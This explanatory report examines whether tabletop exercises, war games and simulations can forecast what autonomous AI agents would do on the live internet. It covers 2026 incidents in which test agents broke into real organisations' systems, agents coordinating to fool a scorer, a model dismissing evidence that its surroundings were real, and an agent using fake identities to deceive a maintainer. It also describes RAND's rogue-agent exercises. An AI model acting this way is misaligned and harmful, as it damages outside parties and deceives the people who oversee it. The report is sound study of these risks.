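# Whether simulation or tabletop exercises can forecast what an autonomous language model would do on the internet

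## What would a useful forecast have to predict, and which methods could supply one?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more text. It can also act once a developer connects it to a web browser, an email account or a command line. Companies, governments and researchers want to predict what would happen if someone let a model with few or no restrictions act by itself on the open internet. Their methods include discussion exercises, war games, replays of old conversations, simulated computer networks and written scenarios. In 2026, agents under test reached real targets on the internet, so researchers can now compare some of this work with real events.

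In an early public attempt in April 2023, a user gave Auto-GPT, a new open-source program that lets a language model break a goal into smaller tasks and carry them out, the goals "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality". According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023), the agent, called ChaosGPT, ran in a "continuous" mode meant to go on until it had finished the task. It searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb. It then started a second agent to research weapons. That agent replied that it was focused only on peace, so ChaosGPT produced a plan to deceive it. The plan failed, ChaosGPT went back to Google, and its only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

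ChaosGPT's failure is weak evidence about later agents. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reported that the model was GPT-3.5, which the user reached through OpenAI's official interface. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* attributed the failure to a lack of intelligence and means, and noted that agents of that generation planned poorly and repeated their mistakes. A later agent given the same instruction could have both the intelligence and the means. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although no human had directed them to, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts. ChaosGPT's failure also leaves most of the interesting questions unanswered, because it never got far enough for anyone to have to stop it.

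### Agents and restrictions

Researchers do not agree on what an agent is. According to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), OpenAI's definition is based on whether the system accomplishes tasks independently for a user, and Anthropic's on whether the model directs its own process and use of tools. At a workshop, Simon Willison (2025) recorded a shorter definition from Hannah Moran of Anthropic: "Agents are models using tools in a loop". Here, an autonomous agent means a language model that uses tools in a loop and can take many steps without a person approving each one. The last condition matters for forecasting and is part of *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents.

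Suppose a user tells such an agent to earn money online. The software around the model, called the harness, passes it the instruction and a list of available tools. The model produces text requesting one of them, say to open a page on a marketplace. The harness opens the page and adds its contents to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats. Notes saved to files serve as memory, so step 400 can draw on what happened at step 3. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for an agent's tools, its permissions, and the systems it can communicate with. Giving the same model a bank login changes its action space and therefore requires a different forecast.

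How long an agent runs alone depends partly on choices made by its developer and users. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) gives an example in which the developer varies the autonomy while keeping the model and tools fixed. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to full automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still watching it.

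"Unrestricted" can mean at least four things, and discussions often confuse them. The first is that the model no longer refuses harmful requests. Developers train most models to refuse, but someone with access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) can train the refusals away. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, though an AI classifier sorted them and the figure counts repositories, some of which may hold the same weights. The second is that a company has switched off the separate filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. The other two meanings concern the setup around the model. The third is that nobody approves its actions, and the fourth is that nothing limits its access to the internet.

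An agent can lack some restrictions and still have others. ChaosGPT had web access and ran continuously, but its user had not removed the model's refusals. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes" and ran without the filters and automatic review that OpenAI applies to its public products, but they got open internet access by breaking out of a restricted environment. A forecast for "an unrestricted agent" therefore has to specify which restrictions are missing. Forecasters also cannot assume that the ordinary model's behaviour carries over, since training a model to stop refusing may change other things about it.

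### Four links from the agent to the harm

A useful forecast of the losses an agent might cause when told to earn money has to cover four separate questions. The first is capability, or what the agent can do, such as open a shop, write convincing advertisements and take payments. The second is propensity, or what it tends to do in that situation, for instance whether it sells goods that do not exist. The third is how people and systems respond, such as whether customers complain and a payment company freezes the account. The fourth is how much harm results, which depends on the sums involved, on refunds, and on how many copies of the agent are running.

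A rough calculation shows how the links combine:

expected loss per run = P(it can) × P(it does, if it can) × P(nobody stops it, if it does) × size of the loss

With invented figures of 0.8, 0.05, 0.5 and $10,000, the expected loss is $200 per run, and one run in fifty does damage, so a thousand runs would produce about twenty frauds. If the true propensity is 0.5 rather than 0.05, the expected loss is $2,000, however carefully someone measured the other three quantities. The formula helps show where knowledge is lacking, but it is too simple for real use. A payment company that has seen three such shops will probably catch the fourth sooner, and an average hides the rare run that goes very badly.

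A simulated marketplace with pretend customers could measure an agent's capability well, and also its propensity if the agent behaves there as it would elsewhere. It would give almost no information about response, because the simulated payment company follows its programmer's rules for freezing accounts. A tabletop exercise could instead present a scenario about the agent to the payment company's real fraud team. The team's reactions would be worth studying, but the exercise would not measure the agent's capability, because the scenario's writer decides what the agent can do.

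Even a company that serves the model to real users sees only part of the chain from the model's actions to their effects. Anthropic's usage data included a group of agents trading cryptocurrency for profit. An AI model gave the group average scores of 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, on scales from 1 to 10, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades had gone through. The same study cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In practice, only about one turn in a thousand in Claude Code ran past 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly, because the first measures the difficulty of a task and the second measures the running time of a program. Still, they are a reason not to read a test score as a description of what agents are doing.

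The table introduces the main methods and the link that each informs best.

| Method | How it works | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | A facilitator leads people in assigned roles through an unfolding fictional crisis, and they discuss what they would do. | Response |
| War game | Opposing players make moves, and an umpire or a set of rules decides the results. | Response, especially against an adversary |
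| Deployment simulation | OpenAI replays earlier users' conversations with an unreleased model to estimate how often it will misbehave. | Propensity |
| Simulated environment | Researchers run the agent in a sandbox, meant to keep its actions away from other systems, or in a cyber range, a simulated network for security training or testing. | Capability, and propensity with more doubt |
| Red-teaming | Testers deliberately search for ways to make a system fail or do harm. | Whether a behaviour is possible at all |
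| Limited live trial | Researchers let the agent act on real systems, with narrow permissions and close supervision. | All four links, on a small scale |
| Threat model | Analysts set out the steps by which a harm would come about. | How the links connect, and the size of the harm |
| Scenario | An author describes one way events could unfold, with or without a probability. | Possibilities that other methods leave out |

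### Predicting, discovering and preparing

Organisers may run an exercise to predict an outcome, to discover possibilities that nobody had considered, or to prepare the people who will have to respond. An exercise that predicts badly may still serve one of the other purposes well.

A British game of 1905 did well at discovery and preparation while getting the outcome wrong. Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months playing through a war between Germany and France, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) credits the game with anticipating the German plan of attack. The Admiralty had expected to carry the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. In the game only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and France lost before help could arrive. The findings prompted officials to rework the plans. In 1914 the British force was in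 the right place in time and Germany lost the opening campaign, in part, the Ministry argues, because of decisions that followed from the game. So the predicted defeat did not happen, and one reason may be that people acted on the prediction. (The Ministry issued the handbook to revive wargaming in the British forces, and its choice of examples probably leans towards successes.)

The handbook also quotes Admiral Chester Nimitz, who recalled in 1950 that American officers had played the war against Japan in so many different ways that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks. His account strongly supports using war games to discover what could happen, but gives much less support for using them to predict what will. When players have tried nearly everything, some game will resemble what happened, and nobody could have known beforehand which one. A single game is also a poor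 way to estimate how often something would happen, since its result depends on the particular players and, as the Ministry notes, war games are hard to repeat.

Many practitioners claim only that exercises prepare people for the future. "Wargames may not predict the future", wrote the RAND analyst Sebastian Bae (2020) in *How Can Wargaming Improve Government Response to Catastrophic Events?*, but a good one can leave people better equipped for it. Tabletop exercises in companies have similar aims. Billy Hurley, in IT Brew, reports advice to judge them by measures such as response time and whether staff pass the problem to the right person. If a bank rehearses the case of the money-earning agent and finds that nobody on the night shift has authority to freeze two hundred accounts at once, that finding is useful even if no agent ever opens an account there.

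Anyone who also wants probabilities has to get them separately. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman propose combining scenario planning with crowdsourced forecasting, which aggregates many people's predictions.

### How to score a forecast

A single probability is hard to check, because an event given a 20% chance can happen even if the forecast was sound. Weather forecasters, who have worked on this problem longer than anyone studying AI, check many forecasts together for calibration, which is the agreement between the stated probabilities and the rates later observed. Events given a 20% chance should happen about one time in five.

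Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who always states the long-run average will be well calibrated and tell nobody anything new. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards telling one case from another. For N forecasts,

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - y_i)^2$$

where x is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the payment company will freeze the agent's account within a week. If it does, the forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it does not, the score is 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time.

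Whether a score is good depends on the baseline, a simple forecast that takes no skill. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) scores ten rain forecasts, which come to 0.095 on the modern scale (the paper's ran from 0 to 2). It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a baseline forecast of 30% each time would have scored 0.21. The usual summary is the Brier skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecasts' score to the baseline's, here 1 − 0.095/0.21, or about 0.55. A skill score of zero means no improvement on the baseline.

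For rare events, a forecast's score can mislead unless it is compared with a baseline. If one of a hundred deployments of the money-earning agent ends in fraud, a forecaster who says 0% every time scores 0.01, which looks excellent. But always saying 1%, the base rate, would have scored 0.0099, so the forecaster's skill is slightly below zero. A second forecaster who gives 30% to three deployments, including the one that goes wrong, and 0% to the rest scores 0.0067, a skill of about 0.32. The raw scores differ by only a third of a percentage point, yet only the second forecaster gave a reason to examine the agent that committed fraud. With one fraud in the sample, luck could explain the whole difference. *Forecast verification*, a reference site by meteorologists, warns that the skill score is unstable in small samples and that rarer events need larger ones.

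Another common baseline in meteorology is persistence, the forecast that conditions will stay as they are. After ChaosGPT, a persistence forecast would have been that the next agent would achieve just as little, and such a forecast gets worse as models improve. A less accurate forecast can also be more useful to someone making a decision. At airports, where missing a fog is worse than a false alarm, forecasters may be right to predict fog too often, even though this worsens their Brier score. The same reasoning could justify overestimating the chance that an agent will attack a real system.

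Only some methods produce a forecast that researchers can score. Replaying past conversations gives a rate of misbehaviour that they can later compare with the rate among real users. A tabletop exercise produces a discussion, which they can score only if the organisers ask participants for probabilities and record them before the events.

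## What happened when autonomous agents reached the live internet in 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that agents had acted against real organisations or people during cybersecurity tests, although nobody had told them to attack anyone outside the tests. Most of the tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which an agent has to break into a mock system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag.

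### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw. Some tasks are accidentally impossible because the flaw gives no way in. OpenAI found afterwards that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. In early July, it set tens of thousands of agents to work on the test, intending each to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model trained for persistence, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

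The most detailed outside account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the three work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They found that on the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered it could leave notes in a store of software packages that all the agents used, and posted a request for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting. By 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They gave one another assignments, and some deliberately risked their own chance of passing to collect information for the rest. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began to grow rapidly on 11 July.

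The agents' apparent motive was to pass the test. Within hours they could work out the correct flag for any task, but they concluded from the ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Much of what they did next was an attempt to fool this scorer, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that they broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI gives more weight to a simpler motive, looking up solutions. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. A forecaster who knew the real scoring rules and reasoned from the agents' incentives would have expected them to stop on the first night.

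Some agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. In a passage that OpenAI published, one agent called it "arguably unauthorized", then added "Yet goal solution". Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase joined in. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to a general inclination to help their peers. Because the behaviour spread from agent to agent, the figure is weak evidence of what one agent would have done alone.

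According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials and some private data, and gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's computing infrastructure. A Hugging Face statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the only customer assets they reached were five datasets of solutions to security challenges. The agents also modified a private code repository, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in software it had shipped, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026). They used two other parties as staging posts, the holder of an account at a storage service and a customer of the cloud company Modal.

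OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. Agents in training runs had been leaving one another notes since May, and an internal team saw some of this that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious traffic, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the package store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the notes, and resumed testing on 7 July.

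The attack on Hugging Face had already died down when the company shut the agents out on 13 July, because a large share of them had stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but do not know why it happened. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Other agents went on attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. Some of these ran on a different research model and used material the earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day.

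The counts in this account are more reliable than its explanations of the agents' motives. The investigators estimate that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board for the week they studied. But the transcripts were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. That model had taken part in the attack, and they found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. At least 96 transcripts also contained records the agents had falsified, though only in small and obvious tests. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could redact non-public information.

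### Claude and the staged internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs from its own records. It found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic, 2026). The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open.

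In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, whose web address happened to match the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library that most Python programmers install software from. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour or so before the library's own security removed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither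 had noticed anything.

Mythos 5 had considered that it might be doing real damage. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern because it did not recognise the authorities that certified its connections as secure, although they were genuine, and because it took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that the scenario was staged. When real security scanners began installing the package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

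In July Anthropic largely accepted this belief as sincere and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. It revised that view in September. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only about 1%. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with stronger evidence that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more often that they might be real but went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of the replays.

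Anthropic now calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. A forecaster who had relied on the model's stated beliefs would have expected it to stop much earlier. The research model's good behaviour also looks less reliable than it did in July, because it continued the attack in most replays.

Anthropic later found a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. This brought the total to seven runs. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts, covering many kinds of training and testing, found nothing else as serious.

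### The maintainer who refused

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks, which AISI conducted to compare results between the networks. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had switched off the developers' filters and left internet access open, so the agents did not have to escape from anything to get online. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

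Most of the 19 belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. According to the technical paper, as summarised by Willison (2026), the agent chose a public open-source project, apparently because it mistakenly believed the project was connected to its task. It proposed a change containing malicious code and used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. When someone else publicly warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and posted under a second name, posing as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. It also emailed the maintainers under false names. The episode lasted about 34.5 hours.

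AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. One member of the public ran the suspect code, but in an isolated environment built for the purpose, and the agent had access to that environment only briefly. AISI judged that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. AISI's first alarm came from general network monitoring on 28 July, three days after the activity began. Staff then shut down all the runs within an hour.

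AISI says the agents did these things to complete the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to wrongly conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going outside the rules. The faulty prompt cannot be the full explanation, since in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went outside them. The prompt identified the networks in scope, as OpenAI points out in its account of the test, but nobody had told the agents to leave the rest of the internet alone. AISI cannot yet say when the main agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or whether it fully did.

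### Later disclosures

In May, during a test that Irregular ran, Google's Gemini got into the websites of three companies. The case became public only in September. Free Press Journal's *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test* reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and used login details from a public repository in the other two. Google says the model mistook the sites for part of the test and stopped each time. Anthropic gave a similar explanation in July and later revised it, so Google's deserves some caution until outsiders have studied the transcripts.

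Google said nothing about the incident until the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) noted that Google had until then been one of the few AI companies without a disclosed lapse of this kind. A company's silence is therefore weak evidence that its agents have stayed within bounds. The Verge also linked Irregular to similar incidents involving Meta and OpenAI, but gave little detail about Meta's.

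A case from October may be more relevant to ordinary deployments because the task was not a hacking exercise. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account based on reporting by BleepingComputer, describes an experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs. The company asked agents for the official answers to nonexistent maths problems, supposedly from a benchmark owned by the research group Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrators' credentials and grading records. Epoch then set up a test address and a channel for agents to message its staff. In three hours it logged 36,411 requests to the address and 487 messages. The researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, but some agents noticed and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the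 model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

### Working out the rates

In AISI's test, 10 of 122 runs is 8.2%. (Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would give 16%, but that counts some runs more than once.) With so few cases the underlying rate could be a good deal higher or lower. The usual way to express this is a 95% interval, calculated by a method whose intervals would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. For a share p of n runs, and with z = 1.96, Wilson's formula gives the two ends of the interval:

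$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

AISI tested Mythos 5 in 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35, so the same formula can be applied to each model.

| Runs | Affected | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
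| AISI, the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| Anthropic, July count | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% | 0.002% to 0.009% |

Anthropic's incident rate is about 4 per 100,000 runs, and AISI's is roughly 1,900 times higher. Most of the gap probably comes from internet access. Every AISI agent had it, but an incident could happen at Anthropic only if someone had first left a connection open by mistake. Anthropic thought Claude could have got online in 141,006 runs, but in the great majority of them Claude may never have come near an open connection. If only 100 runs (an invented figure) had an open connection that Claude could easily reach, six incidents would make a rate of 6%, close to AISI's.

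The two organisations also counted different things. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude got into someone's system, while AISI counted any action outside the test's scope, including failed attempts. AISI's total therefore includes the rejected change to the open-source project, which Anthropic might not have counted. AISI's task was hard, and the faulty prompts made it look impossible in some runs. More than a third of AISI's runs used Mythos 5, the model responsible for nearly all the incidents, while Anthropic's runs covered a wide variety of tests. The developers' filters explain little of the gap, because both organisations ran such tests without them.

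The intervals in the table are too narrow because the formula assumes that runs are independent. One agent at AISI left messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and four of Anthropic's six runs were repeats of a single exercise with the same real company within reach. The OpenAI case is hard to express as a rate at all. The 1,200 agents on the message board would be 4% of the total if OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, and 2% if it launched 60,000. But one agent's message had started the board, and over 90% of the agents on it during the main phase joined the attack, so an analyst could reasonably count either 700 incidents or one.

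None of these figures measures how often an agent would attack someone in an ordinary deployment, because in every case the operator had told the agent to break into something and had turned off the filters that protect the public versions. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and AISI declines to say how likely it would be in other settings. Counting by run also works poorly for a lasting deployment, since an agent left online for a month would be active for about 21 times as long as AISI's main episode.

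### How far the cases resemble an open-ended deployment

Like these agents, one that someone deliberately let loose would deal with real people and companies, act without a person approving its steps, and have hours or days to find ways around obstacles. Anthropic's affected runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and some of OpenAI's agents ran for days. These runs were long for tests but short compared with a deployment that has no planned end.

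However, the task was much narrower. A capture-the-flag exercise ends when the agent hands in the flag, and everything these agents did to outsiders seems to have been aimed at getting it. An agent told to earn money has no such stopping point, but nobody tells it to break into computers, so it may have less reason to try. The October experiment suggests that an impossible task and pressure to continue can lead an agent to hack without being told to, but so far the evidence for that case is second-hand.

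The models were also only partly unrestricted. The Claude models in the July report had their normal safety training, and OpenAI's research model was not one of the versions that developers train to comply with every request. Someone who trained a model not to refuse could get worse behaviour from it than these tests recorded.

The operators were able to switch their agents off, and did so once they knew what was happening. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model by 25 July. But AISI took three days to notice and OpenAI eleven, counting from the first message on the July board, and Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. A private operator might notice no sooner and might not want to intervene. However, few private operators could afford to run tens of thousands of agents at once, and the attack on Hugging Face could hardly have grown as large with fewer.

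## How does a tabletop exercise about a rogue agent work, and what does it produce?

In spring 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, began running an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Small groups had to respond as AI agents that nobody controls ("rogue" agents) took over machines and infrastructure around the world. The scenario was a much larger attack than the one on Hugging Face, which agents broke into more than a year later. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise. The exercise is part of a series about crises on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term that often means AI able to do any intellectual task a person can.

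### A committee meeting in two turns

The exercise lasts two hours and involves 10 to 16 people, who need no preparation. They play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting. Each player represents the interests of one post but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

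In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on a cyberattack that has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is behind it. The players question the briefer, discuss options that their fictional staffs have drawn up, and recommend a course of action to the president.

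The second turn is set a week later. The committee learns that the attackers are autonomous AI agents acting on nobody's behalf. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories. They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown. The players make new recommendations and reconsider their earlier ones. In some runs, the facilitator also asked them to suggest what could have prevented the crisis.

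RAND held the four runs over two months, with different players each time.

| Run | Top officials, current or former | Other government staff, current or former | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 7 | 10 | 18 | 15 | 50 |

Two-thirds of the players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The fourth group was the only one in which every player had government experience, and the third had one such player out of twelve.

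The main product of each run is a set of notes. A dedicated notetaker records the questions that the players' decisions depend on, the capabilities they wish they had, and the ready-made plans ("playbooks") they would need. The notetaker also records needs that the discussion implies but nobody states. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from all the runs and write the report, which may include these unstated needs.

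### What the players asked for

The players' recommendations depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue agent had done it, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first turn could have ruined the best option in the second. The players therefore wanted a faster way to trace such attacks, and they looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

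All four groups wanted to shut down machines that the attacker might be using, but doubted that the government could do it on a large scale. They expected emergency measures to cause economic and social damage, so they wanted to switch off only the riskiest systems, but they did not know which those were. They started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors because they had nothing more detailed. The government would also need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, in case the agents controlled the software. Two groups discussed how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

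The players also found they had no plan. In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the agents, but none knew how best to do it. Suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Players in one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks any response would rely on. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for recovery.

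### What the script settles in advance

RAND's scenario writers decided that the agents would escape, spread across the world and gain control of factories. This amounts to setting the first three probabilities in the earlier loss calculation to 1, so the exercise cannot show how likely those events are. The writers also chose the death toll of 26, so it is not an estimate of the harm.

Even the response link is only partly open. RAND wrote both turns beforehand, so the players' first recommendations have no effect on what they face in the second turn. A group that ordered every suspect data centre offline in the first turn would still find agents all over the world a week later. The exercise can therefore show what players would want to try, but it cannot show whether it would work. (Whether real officials would choose as the players do is a separate question.)

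Readers can easily mistake part of the script for a finding. Many players thought that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue agent, which Smith and colleagues attribute to how far the agents had already spread in the scenario. Without that explanation, the players' view would sound like a forecast about rogue agents in general. If the scenario's writers had confined the agents to three data centres, the players would probably have been more hopeful.

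*Infinite Potential*, a later RAND report in the series, is less careful. It covers seven Societal Warfare games in which China exploits Americans' grievances about AI to stir up unrest. One of its main findings is that hostile messages succeeded because their targets already distrusted the government and AI companies, rather than because the messages were convincing. However, the unrest and the grievances were part of RAND's scenario. The players may well be right about real propaganda, but if so, they already knew it before the games.

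A fixed script lets RAND compare how different people interpret the same events. It also prevents a group from avoiding the hard part of the problem by stopping the agents early. Testing whether the government could coordinate a shutdown requires a scenario in which a shutdown is necessary, however unlikely that may be.

### Exercises with rival roles and teams

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, assigned different roles at its exercise in Washington on 8 April 2025. Some participants played US agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, and others played foreign actors, including China. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. The organisers later added signs of foreign interference and the possibility that China had discovered AGI. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one participant, Peter Huang,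 as concluding: "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". Huang also doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover every contingency, which is a problem for any exercise that mainly recommends writing a plan.

IST wanted to test a belief among experts in its working group that AI companies and researchers were thinking about loss of control in detail while policymakers had little idea what it was. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports that two tabletop exercises confirmed a "very real" gap in knowledge and perception. The belief is plausible, but a crisis exercise is a weak test of it. A better test would ask both groups the same questions and compare their answers. In April, IST also presented its own research on AI risks to participants before the scenario began, which could have affected what they noticed.

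Unlike RAND's and IST's formats, Intelligence Rising needs an umpire to work out who wins. It is closer to a war game, although its developers call it a tabletop exercise. In the standard version, four teams play two governments and two technology companies racing to develop very powerful AI. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as imposing a sanction or stealing a rival's secrets, and divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree" that shows which advances depend on which. The teams commit to their choices before seeing one another's. The facilitator then works out what happens, using numbers that track each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power.

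In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew lessons from 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. In the games, companies usually raced one another and often neglected safety internally while stressing it to governments. Theft of models or technical secrets was among the most common events, and teams that had neglected security were often caught unprepared late in the game. Good endings almost always required cooperation between rivals. The findings on theft are relevant to rogue agents because a thief can remove a stolen model's restrictions.

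In Intelligence Rising, both the players' and the facilitator's decisions affect what happens next. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain in a 2024 preprint that facilitators used their own judgement to resolve open-ended actions, and that they differed somewhat in how they decided whether an advanced AI system turned out to be safe. The most important event in the game for anyone worried about rogue agents therefore depends partly on who runs the session. The three facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the preprint. They acknowledge "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions", and report that running the games has made them considerably more worried about an AI race leading to war. But their own rulings led to the wars in the games, so their greater worry is poor evidence that a real race would end that way.

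The game's designers made AI progress faster than they expected it to be, to shake players' assumptions and to keep the world of the game politically familiar. By 2024 this pace had turned out to be closer to reality than their own estimates. They had chosen it as a teaching device, so its accuracy is little evidence of their skill at forecasting. They also left start-ups out of the main roles, and later pointed out that small companies had gone on to lead much of the innovation.

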